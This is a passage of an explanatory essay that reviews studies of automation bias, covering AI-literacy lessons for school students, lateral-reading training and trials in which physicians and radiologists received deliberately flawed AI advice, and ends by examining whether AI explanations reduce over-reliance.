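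More accurate automation tends to increase automation bias, according to the study of prescribing software. The Berlin results suggest that this is partly because users soon learn to watch an aid that fails once in ten cases. If it fails once in 10,000, most of them may never see a failure and have only the warning to go on. Planted failures in training could replace the missing experience, but their effect would have to last until the aid really fails. In Berlin, the longest interval between an early false diagnosis and the final one was about two hours.

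## Lessons for school students: a text to read and a workshop to practise in

Many schools now teach pupils about AI by showing them its mistakes. *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026) describes a training session for teachers in Charleston, South Carolina, where the instructor asked an AI tool for a world map. The map labelled Mali "Mail" and Egypt "Sopth", and she recommended the demonstration for teaching children not to trust such tools too much. The Berlin students who met failures in training became more watchful only for the kind of failure they had met. Pupils who see the map learn that AI can make obvious errors, but a wrong refund deadline is harder to spot.

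Few researchers have tested whether lessons about chatbots change what school students do with a chatbot's output. An experiment in Estonia used a short text, one in France used a workshop, and their results differed. The largest effects came from older trials in which students learned to check websites.

### Four minutes of reading

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Four of the solutions were wrong. Beforehand, 17 of the students read a general introduction to ChatGPT, which took them just under a minute on average. The other 19 read the same introduction plus sections on how the program predicts the next piece of text, what mistakes it makes and how to use it wisely, with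 screenshots of real errors. They spent 4.3 minutes reading.

The students who read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% for those given the short introduction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1%, and this difference was statistically significant. They made the correct choice about ChatGPT's advice 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the short-introduction group.

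They nonetheless felt better informed. On a four-point scale, they rated how much they had learned about how ChatGPT works at 3.37, against 2.77 in the other group, and about how to use it wisely at 3.42, against 2.77. The gap was small and not significant for ChatGPT's limitations and risks (2.95 against 2.77), which matter most when deciding whether to accept an answer. Puppart and Aru suggest that the students may already have known about these.

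Knowing that ChatGPT makes mistakes evidently didn't help the students much in finding them. In a puzzle about weighing five objects, ChatGPT's working gave one object a weight of minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students still accepted its answer. Students rejected a wrong answer 69 times, but then picked the right one from four options only 22 times, or 32%, when blind guessing would give 25%. On a puzzle about two inaccurate clocks, 18 students rejected ChatGPT's answer, but only one of them found the correct time.

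Students could check these answers only by redoing the work, which many of them couldn't do. In terms of the earlier formula, the chance that a check would expose the error was low, and reading a text about language models couldn't raise it. Reading about prompts couldn't help either, because the students saw only screenshots and couldn't prompt ChatGPT.

The rise in rejected right answers may be partly an artefact of how the question was worded. After each screenshot, the students answered "Do you use ChatGPT's recommendation?" A student who had worked out the answer herself and found that ChatGPT agreed could truthfully say no, and Puppart and Aru would count her as rejecting good advice. She would then find her answer missing from the options, because they had removed ChatGPT's answer to stop people from clicking "no" automatically. If the longer text encouraged students to think for themselves,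 some of the extra rejections may have come from students who knew that ChatGPT was right.

Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers (a correlation of −0.41), which Puppart and Aru connect to slower, more analytical thinking. But students who took longer over right answers also rejected more of those (0.35), so slower students were more inclined to reject answers, right or wrong. The longer text didn't slow students down, as both groups took about a minute and a half per puzzle.

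### Working out the discrimination score

Signal detection theory scores wariness and discrimination separately. It assumes that each answer makes an impression on the student, from very dubious to very convincing, and that she accepts any answer above some threshold. Impressions vary from answer to answer, but if she can tell right answers from wrong ones at all, the right ones are more convincing on average. The discrimination score, *d′* (pronounced "d prime"), is the difference between the average impressions of right and wrong answers, in standard deviations.

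Nobody can observe the impressions, but the acceptance rates are enough to estimate the distance if the impressions follow a bell curve:

*d′* = *z*(share of right answers accepted) − *z*(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, turning 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. A student's *d′* is 0 if she accepts right and wrong answers equally often, however trusting or suspicious she is.

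The share of right answers accepted is 100% minus the share rejected, so it was 80.9% for students with the short introduction and 63.2% for those with the longer text. The rest is subtraction:

| | Short introduction | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| *z* of that share | 0.87 | 0.34 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| *z* of that share | 0.15 | −0.03 |
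| *d′* | about 0.73 | about 0.37 |

On these numbers, the students who read the longer text were warier and also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination fell by half. Readiness to accept, which is the average of the two *z* values, fell from 0.51 to 0.15, where 0 means no leaning either way.

This is more an illustration of the method than a finding about AI lessons. The calculation uses group averages from 36 people who each judged eight answers. Even if all 288 decisions were independent, the margin of error on the difference in *d′* would be about ±0.6, which is larger than the difference of 0.36.

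The small sample also limits what we can conclude from the study about over-reliance. The observed drop of seven percentage points is compatible with a true drop of 27 points or a rise of 13. The study had a good chance of detecting a benefit only if it was at least about 25 points, which is a large effect to expect from four minutes of reading. Puppart and Aru also excluded five students who skimmed the longer text in under 30 seconds. That makes sense for measuring how the text affects people who read it, but some students will skim it when a school hands it out.

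Puppart and Aru doubt that the longer text just put students off ChatGPT, because a general aversion should have reduced over-reliance too. But the data don't rule out that explanation. If the text had made students warier and left their discrimination at 0.73, they would have accepted about 35% of the wrong answers. They accepted 48.7%, but the data are still consistent with a drop from 55.9% to 35%.

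Reading a text may sometimes be enough. Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI. Puppart and Aru also note that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT.

### Two hours of practice

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop in which French middle school students, aged about 13 to 15, worked with a language model themselves. The workshop first covered how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong, and the class discussed common faults in the models' output. Small groups then received a goal and a prompt. They predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory response, tried it, judged the result, and revised the prompt or continued the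 conversation if needed.

Two days later, 76 of these students and 40 who had not attended the workshop used a chatbot to work on six science problems that had not come up in the workshop. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which students could use or replace with their own. Three of the prompts left out information that the chatbot needed, and nobody told the students. After reading each response, students judged whether it was correct, asked a follow-up question if they wanted to, and wrote a final answer in their own words.

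| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Final score, out of 20 | 11.38 | 10.29 |

The differences in poor prompts, follow-up questions and final scores were statistically significant. But the students may not have become better at recognising poor prompts; they may just have become readier to write their own. Clerc and colleagues calculated *d′* for each student, counting acceptance of a good prompt as correct and acceptance of a poor one as a mistake. It averaged 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

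Students' judgements of the chatbot's responses give better evidence that they could tell good from poor. Those who had attended the workshop distinguished more sharply between responses to good prompts and responses to poor ones. However, this comparison covers only cases where the student had accepted the suggested prompt, and the two groups accepted somewhat different sets of prompts.

The workshop also seems to have helped students with what to do after rejecting a prompt. When students who hadn't attended replaced a good prompt with their own, their answers scored 4.3 points lower than when they accepted one. Workshop students' scores showed no such drop. Workshop students who asked more follow-up questions also wrote better answers, while the other students didn't benefit from asking more. Being suspicious was of little use to students who didn't know what to ask for instead, just as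 rejecting ChatGPT's answer was of little use to Estonian students who couldn't solve the puzzle.

Questionnaires would not have shown any of this. Students' ratings of their own knowledge of AI, their trust in it and its usefulness did not correlate with their final scores (0.01), and a general questionnaire about how they monitor their own thinking did no better (0.04). Neither reliably predicted what they did with prompts and responses. The students' answers about AI barely changed after the workshop, although their behaviour differed from that of the other group. In Estonia, students rated themselves higher but did not make better decisions.

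The French study has serious limits. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable rather than at random, so the workshop classes may have been better at science to begin with. They analysed the students as independent even though classmates share teachers and lessons, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Roughly a quarter of the students who attended the workshop, 27 in all, missed the test because of end-of-year scheduling, and a gap of one point out of 20 could depend on who was missing. The two-day delay is longer than the few minutes in Skitka's simulator, but still short.

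More importantly, the study did not measure verification. Clerc and colleagues deliberately excluded checking facts against outside sources from both the workshop and the test. The poor prompts in the study led to incomplete answers, and a follow-up question can fill such gaps. But the reply comes from the same chatbot, so asking more follow-up questions might not have helped students if the answers had been complete, fluent and false.

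### Leaving the page

Lessons in checking against outside sources are older than ChatGPT. Sam Wineburg and colleagues at Stanford University compared how professional fact-checkers, historians and students judge unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on the page and study its design, address and references. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs and searched for what others said about the organisation behind the site. Wineburg calls the fact-checkers' approach lateral reading and staying on the page vertical reading.

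Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, turned the fact-checkers' habit into six lessons for high school government classes. One sample lesson starts with the Against Malaria Foundation's website. The teacher first reads it vertically and points out reasons to doubt it, such as its plain design, simple language, ".com" address and prominent requests for money. Students then search elsewhere and find that the charity is well respected. Next comes a post by a doctor with more than 280,000 followers, and a search shows that the US Food and Drug Administration had warned him about illegal claims for his products. The lesson therefore shows students that lateral reading can give them reason to trust a source as well as to doubt one, which the garbled map alone does not.

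The trial compared 271 students who had these lessons with 228 who had the usual course. Andrews (2022), in *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, reports that the students who took the lessons doubled their scores on a test of judging online sources. They still earned only half of the possible points.

*Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial with 230 first-year college students. It compared sections of a civics course taught by the same instructors. Some sections spent three classes learning lateral reading and three practising it, with three homework assignments. Before and after, students rated how far they trusted four pieces of online content and explained why. Some of the content was accurate, so students could not do well by distrusting everything. A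 response got the top score, 4, only if the student had searched elsewhere and reached the right verdict.

Students who took the six classes on fact-checking then got the top score on an average of 1.07 of the four problems, compared with 0.03 for students who did not. On the full scale from 0 to 4, the averages were 2.22 and 1.15. That gap is about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a classroom experiment, although it looks bigger measured this way because the untrained students' scores hardly varied. After adjusting for other differences, Brodsky and colleagues estimate that the lessons multiplied the odds of a higher score by 5.7. On average, the trained students still missed the top score on about three of the four problems.

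Other trials found similar results. In *Lateral reading* (2021), 87 college students took four one-hour online modules, after which the number who left a site to consult another source rose from three to 67. *Civic Online Reasoning Across the Curriculum* (2022) reports that 574 students improved at judging online content after similar lessons in their biology and geography courses.

The best evidence that the habit lasts comes from Canada, where the education charity CIVIX tested its lateral-reading programme, CTRL-F, on students in grades 7 to 12. According to CIVIX's *The Evidence*, students read laterally 11% of the time before the programme and 59% a week after it, with no decline six weeks after it ended. CIVIX has an interest in the result, but it used outside evaluators. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues report in *Instruction Increases Canadian Students’ Preference for and Use of Lateral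 Reading Strategies* that, of 2,278 students, 994 took the delayed test and 316 were in classes with a matched comparison group. Six weeks is still far longer than the roughly two hours over which the Berlin researchers could follow the effect of a failure.

### Practice, routine, length or an easier test

The students in these trials mostly already knew that they should check. Before any lessons, students in the civics course correctly answered 74% of questions about how the media work, but only 7% got the top score on even one problem. Brodsky, Lodhi and colleagues asked 157 other students how they would decide whether to trust an article (*Fact-checking Instruction Strengthens the Association between Attitudes and Use of Lateral Reading*, 2022). Before the course, 56% said their first choice would be to check it against another source (lateral reading). On five actual problems, the same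 students read laterally an average of 0.31 times. Students who preferred lateral reading were more likely than others to do it only after instruction and practice.

Students who completed more of the homework also did more lateral reading. This suggests that practice matters but doesn't prove it, because diligent students do more homework and probably check more anyway.

A specific routine may matter as much. A student told to "search for what others say about this organisation" knows what to do next, while one told that "ChatGPT can make reasoning errors" has to work that out. After trying an early version of their lessons on 441 students, Wineburg and colleagues concluded that the main way to improve them was to teach fewer strategies more thoroughly. A good routine also makes checking quicker and more likely to expose an error. A minute on Wikipedia can often settle who runs a website,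 but no equally quick search would have settled the Estonian puzzles.

The length of the training explains less of the difference in results than it might seem to. The French workshop was about 30 times as long as the Estonian reading, and the lateral-reading courses were longer still, but Skitka's students improved after a lesson that probably took minutes. That lesson told them exactly what to compare with what, and the gauges were on the same screen.

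The tests also differed in ways that favoured the longer lessons. Puppart and Aru counted only whether students accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Clerc and colleagues measured how students handled prompts, which the students had practised two days earlier. The scorers in the civics course gave the top mark, a 4, only to students who used the method the course taught, so an untrained student who correctly distrusted a page without searching could not get one.

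Most of the lateral-reading trials also relied on students' written explanations. Students could leave out a search they had made, or mention one because they knew their instructor would approve. The bigger problem is that the test asked students how far they trusted the content and why, which is a strong hint to check it. People don't get that hint when they receive an answer from an AI in everyday life.

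He also can't use the whole routine. Looking up who runs a website helps him judge a charity's or doctor's site, but knowing who runs the chatbot won't show him whether 28 days is right. He would need to find the original source or a second account of the same claim, which are the other parts of lateral reading. These trials predate ChatGPT and tested students on web pages and posts whose authors they could look up.

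A trial in Chongqing, China, could separate some of these explanations. *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Xiong, 2026) describes an experiment with 480 vocational students in 24 classes. Half the classes learned a five-step decision routine over four weekly 45-minute sessions. In the routine, students define the decision, review the evidence, assess alternatives, clarify their criteria, and then act and update. The other classes spent the same time on the same career-planning course without the routine, so teaching time could not explain a difference in results. Teachers gradually withdrew the written prompts for each step, and students then judged ten pieces of AI advice without them. Some pieces had a factual error, a missing constraint or another flaw. Others were correct, and a student who had only become more suspicious would do badly on those.

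Data collection ended in May 2026, but Xiong has not posted any results in the trial registry. The results will need careful reading because Xiong registered the trial only after it was complete, so outsiders can't confirm which outcomes the researchers chose in advance. Also, among students who had used AI in the sessions, 114 of the 120 who learned the routine took the test of AI advice, compared with 103 of the 120 who didn't learn it. The sessions had web search switched off, so the trial can show whether students weigh advice better, but not whether they look anything up.

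## Physicians with twenty hours of AI training

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. They report in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* that the physicians' diagnoses were much less accurate when some of ChatGPT's advice was wrong than when all of it was sound. Doctors should be better placed to check such advice than the Estonian students were with their maths puzzles, because they usually know enough medicine to question a wrong diagnosis and a 20-hour course can teach much more than a four-minute text.

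### Six cases in 75 minutes

The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. LUMS says the 20 hours of training in an earlier trial by the same team included how to recognise AI errors. Neither the abstract of the new trial nor its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), mentions practice on planted errors, the kind of training that worked in Berlin.

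After the course, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. They could use conventional medical resources and read a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for each patient. Half the physicians were offered the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

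For each patient, physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against them, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Under the registered scoring plan, each plausible diagnosis earned one point. The other parts earned one point for a partly correct or reasonable answer and two for the best one. A physician who put ChatGPT's wrong diagnosis first could therefore still earn points by listing the right one second. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing who had received which advice.

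| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of the first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

(The differences are larger than simple subtraction would give because the researchers adjusted them statistically.)

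These averages understate the effect of wrong recommendations, because half the recommendations in the second group were sound. If both groups did equally well on the three sound cases, the whole loss came from the other three, where it was twice the average, or about 28 points on the reasoning score. The physicians would then have put the right diagnosis first in 54% to 62% of the cases with planted errors, depending on whether the estimate uses the adjusted or the raw difference.

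### Misled, or only not helped

Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias, but comparing right and wrong advice can't establish that. Suppose a physician sees at once that a recommendation is wrong, ignores it and works out the case alone. She will still tend to score lower than a colleague who got the right answer from ChatGPT, because she had no help.

That help can raise scores a lot. LUMS reports that in the team's earlier trial, 58 physicians who had also taken 20 hours of training scored 71% on average with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional online resources. That 28-point advantage is as large as the estimated loss on the cases with planted errors. The match may be a coincidence, since the two trials differed in how physicians used ChatGPT and perhaps in the cases. But it means that much of the loss could have come from lacking that help rather than from misplaced trust.

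A group working without ChatGPT would have helped to separate the two. So would a count of how often physicians gave the wrong diagnosis that the researchers had planted, since someone who misses a diagnosis unaided will often make a different mistake. The registration lists neither, and its only outcomes are the reasoning score and the final diagnosis score.

It lists no measure of checking either. The 70% figure is the share of physicians who consulted the decision aid, not the share who checked its advice. It would include a physician who looked up the disease ChatGPT suggested and found that two symptoms didn't fit, as well as one who copied the suggestion into her answer. The verification and detection rates are both unknown, although the researchers could have recorded which references physicians opened after reading the advice, much as the Berlin simulator recorded clicks.

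Checking the AI's output may also have taken a lot of effort. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) suggests that judging a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. A radiologist can take just seconds to inspect a spot that a program has marked on a scan, but a physician with 12 minutes per patient may not have time to work through the case twice.

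### The untrained physicians

Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the results show that 20 hours of training did not remove the harm from wrong advice, but not whether it reduced that harm. Planted errors lowered the trained physicians' scores by an average of 14 points over the six cases. If untrained physicians would have lost 28 points, the course halved the harm. If they would have lost 14, it had no effect, and if they would have lost eight, it increased the harm, perhaps by making people overconfident. Sánchez also concludes that the trial neither estimates the effect of training nor shows that training is ineffective.

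To find out, researchers would need to assign physicians at random to the AI course or to a course of equal length on something else, and then split each group again between sound and flawed advice. The effect of training on the harm would be

(loss from flawed advice without training) − (loss from flawed advice with training).

Results from the groups given sound advice would show whether the trained physicians had learned to identify errors or had, like the Estonian students, started rejecting good recommendations too.

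Such a trial would not have to be very large. The margin of error on the 14-point loss was about ±5.7 points with 22 physicians in each group. If answers varied about as much in the new trial, four groups of 22 would let researchers estimate the effect of training to within about 8 points, which would probably be enough to detect a course that halved a 28-point loss. Reliably detecting a course that reduced the loss by seven points would take about 240 physicians.

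No one appears to have published a trial of this kind in 2025 or 2026. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found one randomised trial that bears on whether training protects physicians, the one with no untrained group. The review excluded preprints and was not meant to be exhaustive, so it could have missed another. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot where second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits and then used a chatbot in a web exercise, but the students had not yet begun their clinical training.

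The Lahore team's other trials also lacked an untrained comparison group, so they don't show how much the course itself achieved. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, the earlier trial, trained everyone and then randomised access to the language model. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues recruited 72 AI-trained physicians. Half also saw ratings of ChatGPT's accuracy, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, so the course had evidently left room for improvement.

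Comparing trials gives only weak evidence of whether the course helped. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues, with no training, in which 50 physicians solved complex cases and half of the physicians used GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without. The trained physicians in Pakistan gained 28 points from GPT-4o. The course may have contributed to this larger gain, but they also had more room to improve, since their colleagues without the model scored only 43%, and the two trials used different models. Even if the course did help physicians benefit from good advice, it may not have helped them resist bad advice.

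### Experience with mammograms

Medical expertise may protect people from wrong advice even if an AI course doesn't. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested this with 27 radiologists of varying experience. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system but actually prepared by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

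| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced readers gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, though they still got more than half of the ratings wrong. If they had simply been more suspicious of the system, they would probably have given fewer correct ratings when the suggestion was right. They seem to have been better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, presumably because they could judge the image better themselves.

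The size of these drops is weak evidence of what would happen in an ordinary clinic. Sánchez points out that 30% of the suggestions were wrong, a far higher share than in systems that hospitals use, and that no patient would suffer from a wrong rating. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch proposed teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The experiment tested neither idea, and imposed accountability had no significant effect on the airline pilots.

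The table also compares wrong advice with right advice, so it has the same weakness as the trial in Pakistan. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) avoids this by having nine readers assess the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63.3% of the time without the AI and 23.3% of the time with it. The figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on 30 ratings, probably from three readers looking at ten scans, so the lack of change among the most experienced readers may describe only three people.

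A simulation with 20 radiology residents had a similar result. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports an odds ratio of 0.09 for level of training, meaning the more advanced residents had about a tenth the odds of showing automation bias. The paper calls for larger studies to confirm an effect this strong.

### Trainees and an autism program

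Expertise can also lead people to ignore good advice. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians whether children described in real medical records should be referred for an autism evaluation. About half had completed their medical training, and the rest were students or trainees. None had formal education in AI. Each judged four children, two with the help of a program that underlined relevant behaviours in the notes and suggested a diagnosis.

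| | Medical training incomplete | Medical training complete |
|---|---|---|
| No program | 65% correct (20 decisions) | 68% correct (22 decisions) |
| Program right | 69% correct (16 decisions) | 56% correct (16 decisions) |
| Program wrong | 0% correct (4 decisions) | 67% correct (6 decisions) |

Leroy and colleagues conclude that expertise suppresses automation bias but makes clinicians rely too much on their own diagnostic habits. The first claim fits the studies of radiologists, but this study includes too few decisions to add much. Among the ten decisions with wrong advice, a split as uneven as none out of four and four out of six would arise by chance about 8% of the time if training made no difference. The evidence for the second claim is even weaker. When the advice was right, the trained clinicians made nine correct decisions out of 16 and the trainees made 11.

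Six of the ten decisions made with wrong advice concerned the same child, called River in the study. The researchers had mistakenly left a sentence in River's notes stating that the child had autism. The program suggested otherwise, and four of the six clinicians who saw its suggestion reached the wrong decision. Those four may have deferred to the program, but three of the six clinicians who read River's notes without it were also wrong.

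Clinicians were also about as confident when the program was wrong as when it was right. Leroy and colleagues recommend that hospitals combine such programs with AI literacy training, although their study didn't test this training.

### Where expertise helps less

Airline pilots are also experts, yet in the flight simulator they made the same kinds of errors as undergraduates. They probably differed from the radiologists because the tasks made different demands. A radiologist has to look at the mammogram to rate it, and her experience determines how much she can see in it. In the cockpit, the evidence was easy to interpret, but it was on other instruments that a pilot might not look at. Expertise should therefore raise the detection rate more than the verification rate. A specialist who reads a chatbot's summary of a patient's file without opening the file is more like the pilot than the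 radiologist.

Professionals are vulnerable to omission errors too. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. On examinations where the AI had missed a cancer, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI. The test set contained far more AI errors than normal screening would, but the readers screened mammograms professionally and could see the images themselves.

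Some of the problem may not be specific to AI. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, physicians received the same incorrect advice, which they were told came from either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A course on how language models work may do little to change a general tendency to accept advice when unsure. More medical knowledge might help physicians judge advice from either source, because they would be unsure less often.

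Using AI may weaken the expertise that protects people from its errors. Budzyń and colleagues, whose study Sánchez also covers, compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced a program that spots adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The 19 endoscopists were experienced, but they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the change and 22.4% after it. The study was not randomized and covered only the three months before and after the change, so a different mix of patients could explain the fall.

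## Explanations, sources and confidence displays

Besides training users, designers can change what users see. If a chatbot gives its reasons, the man with the train ticket might notice that one of them applies only to season tickets. A link to the train company's terms lets him look up the deadline, and a mark on "28 days" shows him which part of the answer to check. Designers hope that people will accept fewer wrong answers if they can see the grounds for an answer or its weak points.

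### Highlighted words and highlighted paths

Early experiments seemed to support this hope, because people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. Anything that made people accept more of its advice would have raised their scores. On the fake hotel reviews mentioned earlier, people with the AI's help were right about 75% of the time, but would have been right 87% of the time if they had copied all of its answers.

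Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave a short written argument for a logic question. The AI's help made people more accurate, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

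Highlighting can have this effect by leading people to stop reading early. In one beer review, the first sentence was highlighted, and a participant who stopped there could easily miss the negative ending. In a pilot study, people relied less on wrong answers when the highlights also included words supporting the opposite verdict. Bansal and colleagues then tried showing both sides only when the AI was unsure, but this didn't make people significantly more accurate.

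Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found a task where explanations did help. An AI suggested the exit from a maze and was right 80% of the time. Half of the 340 participants in the first experiment also saw the AI's path to that exit highlighted, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. The highlighting made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers than those who didn't.

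The path let people check the suggestion by following a line and looking for places where it crossed a wall. Otherwise they had to solve the maze, which is hard at that size. In the earlier formula for when a check is worthwhile, the path lowered *c*, the effort a check takes, and probably raised *d*, the chance that the check would expose an error. Two further experiments found a larger drop in over-reliance when the explanation was easier to use. A written argument for a logic question saves less effort, because reading it critically is about as much work as answering the question.

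The mazes were a favourable case, though, because every wrong path broke a rule that anyone could see, whereas a wrong refund deadline looks like a right one. Participants had also practised with the AI, received immediate feedback and seen it make mistakes, much like the Berlin students who encountered failures in training. Both maze groups had this practice, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but it may have made people more willing to use the path as a check.

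### Whether an explanation lets the user test the answer

The mazes fit the argument of *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps the user verify the answer. Most explanations instead describe how the AI reached the answer, for example by listing the factors that counted most. Such a list can look sensible when the answer is wrong or strange when it is right, and people can easily explain away a mismatch.

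An explanation can therefore help a user verify an answer without accurately describing how the AI produced it. If a user asks when a treaty was signed and the AI shows a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia, the user can check the date against that sentence even if the AI got it some other way. A perfectly accurate account of the AI's calculations might not help the user check the date at all. Sometimes an explanation can confirm an answer but not refute it. For example, a legal path through a maze proves that the maze has a way out, but if the AI shows an illegal path, there may still be a legal one.

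Fok and Weld list 29 earlier tests of explanations. The explanation let people verify the answer in only five, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not, and in the remaining three, people did just as well without the explanation. The results were already public when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, so this pattern supports their argument less than a successful prediction would.

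### Explanations in the clinic

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested explanations that showed which parts of a chest X-ray had influenced an AI's diagnosis. They asked 457 clinicians in 13 US states to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. An ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. Explanations appeared to reduce the biased model's harm by about two points, but this difference could easily be due to chance, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

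According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanation images shown to clinicians revealed that the biased model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this could have discounted the model's advice. She would still have had to make the diagnosis herself, because the highlighted bones didn't indicate whether the patient had pneumonia.

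Later studies with other explanations found small gains or none. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction. It reached 88.5% when they also saw which areas of the scan had influenced the prediction, but this further rise was not statistically significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations written to resemble a dermatologist's reasoning increased clinicians' trust in the AI and confidence in their diagnoses, but clinicians were no more accurate than when they saw only the AI's prediction. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* found that accuracy among 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with explanations,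 although 20 of them did worse.

The most encouraging result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists spot GPT-4's errors.

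Their other figures give that conclusion only mixed support. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time if they saw the step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% if they saw the plain version. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%), so those radiologists had better advice. The reasoning still had an advantage in one statistical model that adjusted for the quality of the advice, but the advantage was no longer significant on cases where every version of the advice was equally right or wrong. Radiologists who instead saw a list of five possible diagnoses followed the top one 63% to 80% of the time when it was wrong, so offering alternatives did not make people more critical here. These comparisons are rough because the versions made mistakes on different patients.

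### Reasons and links below a chatbot's answer

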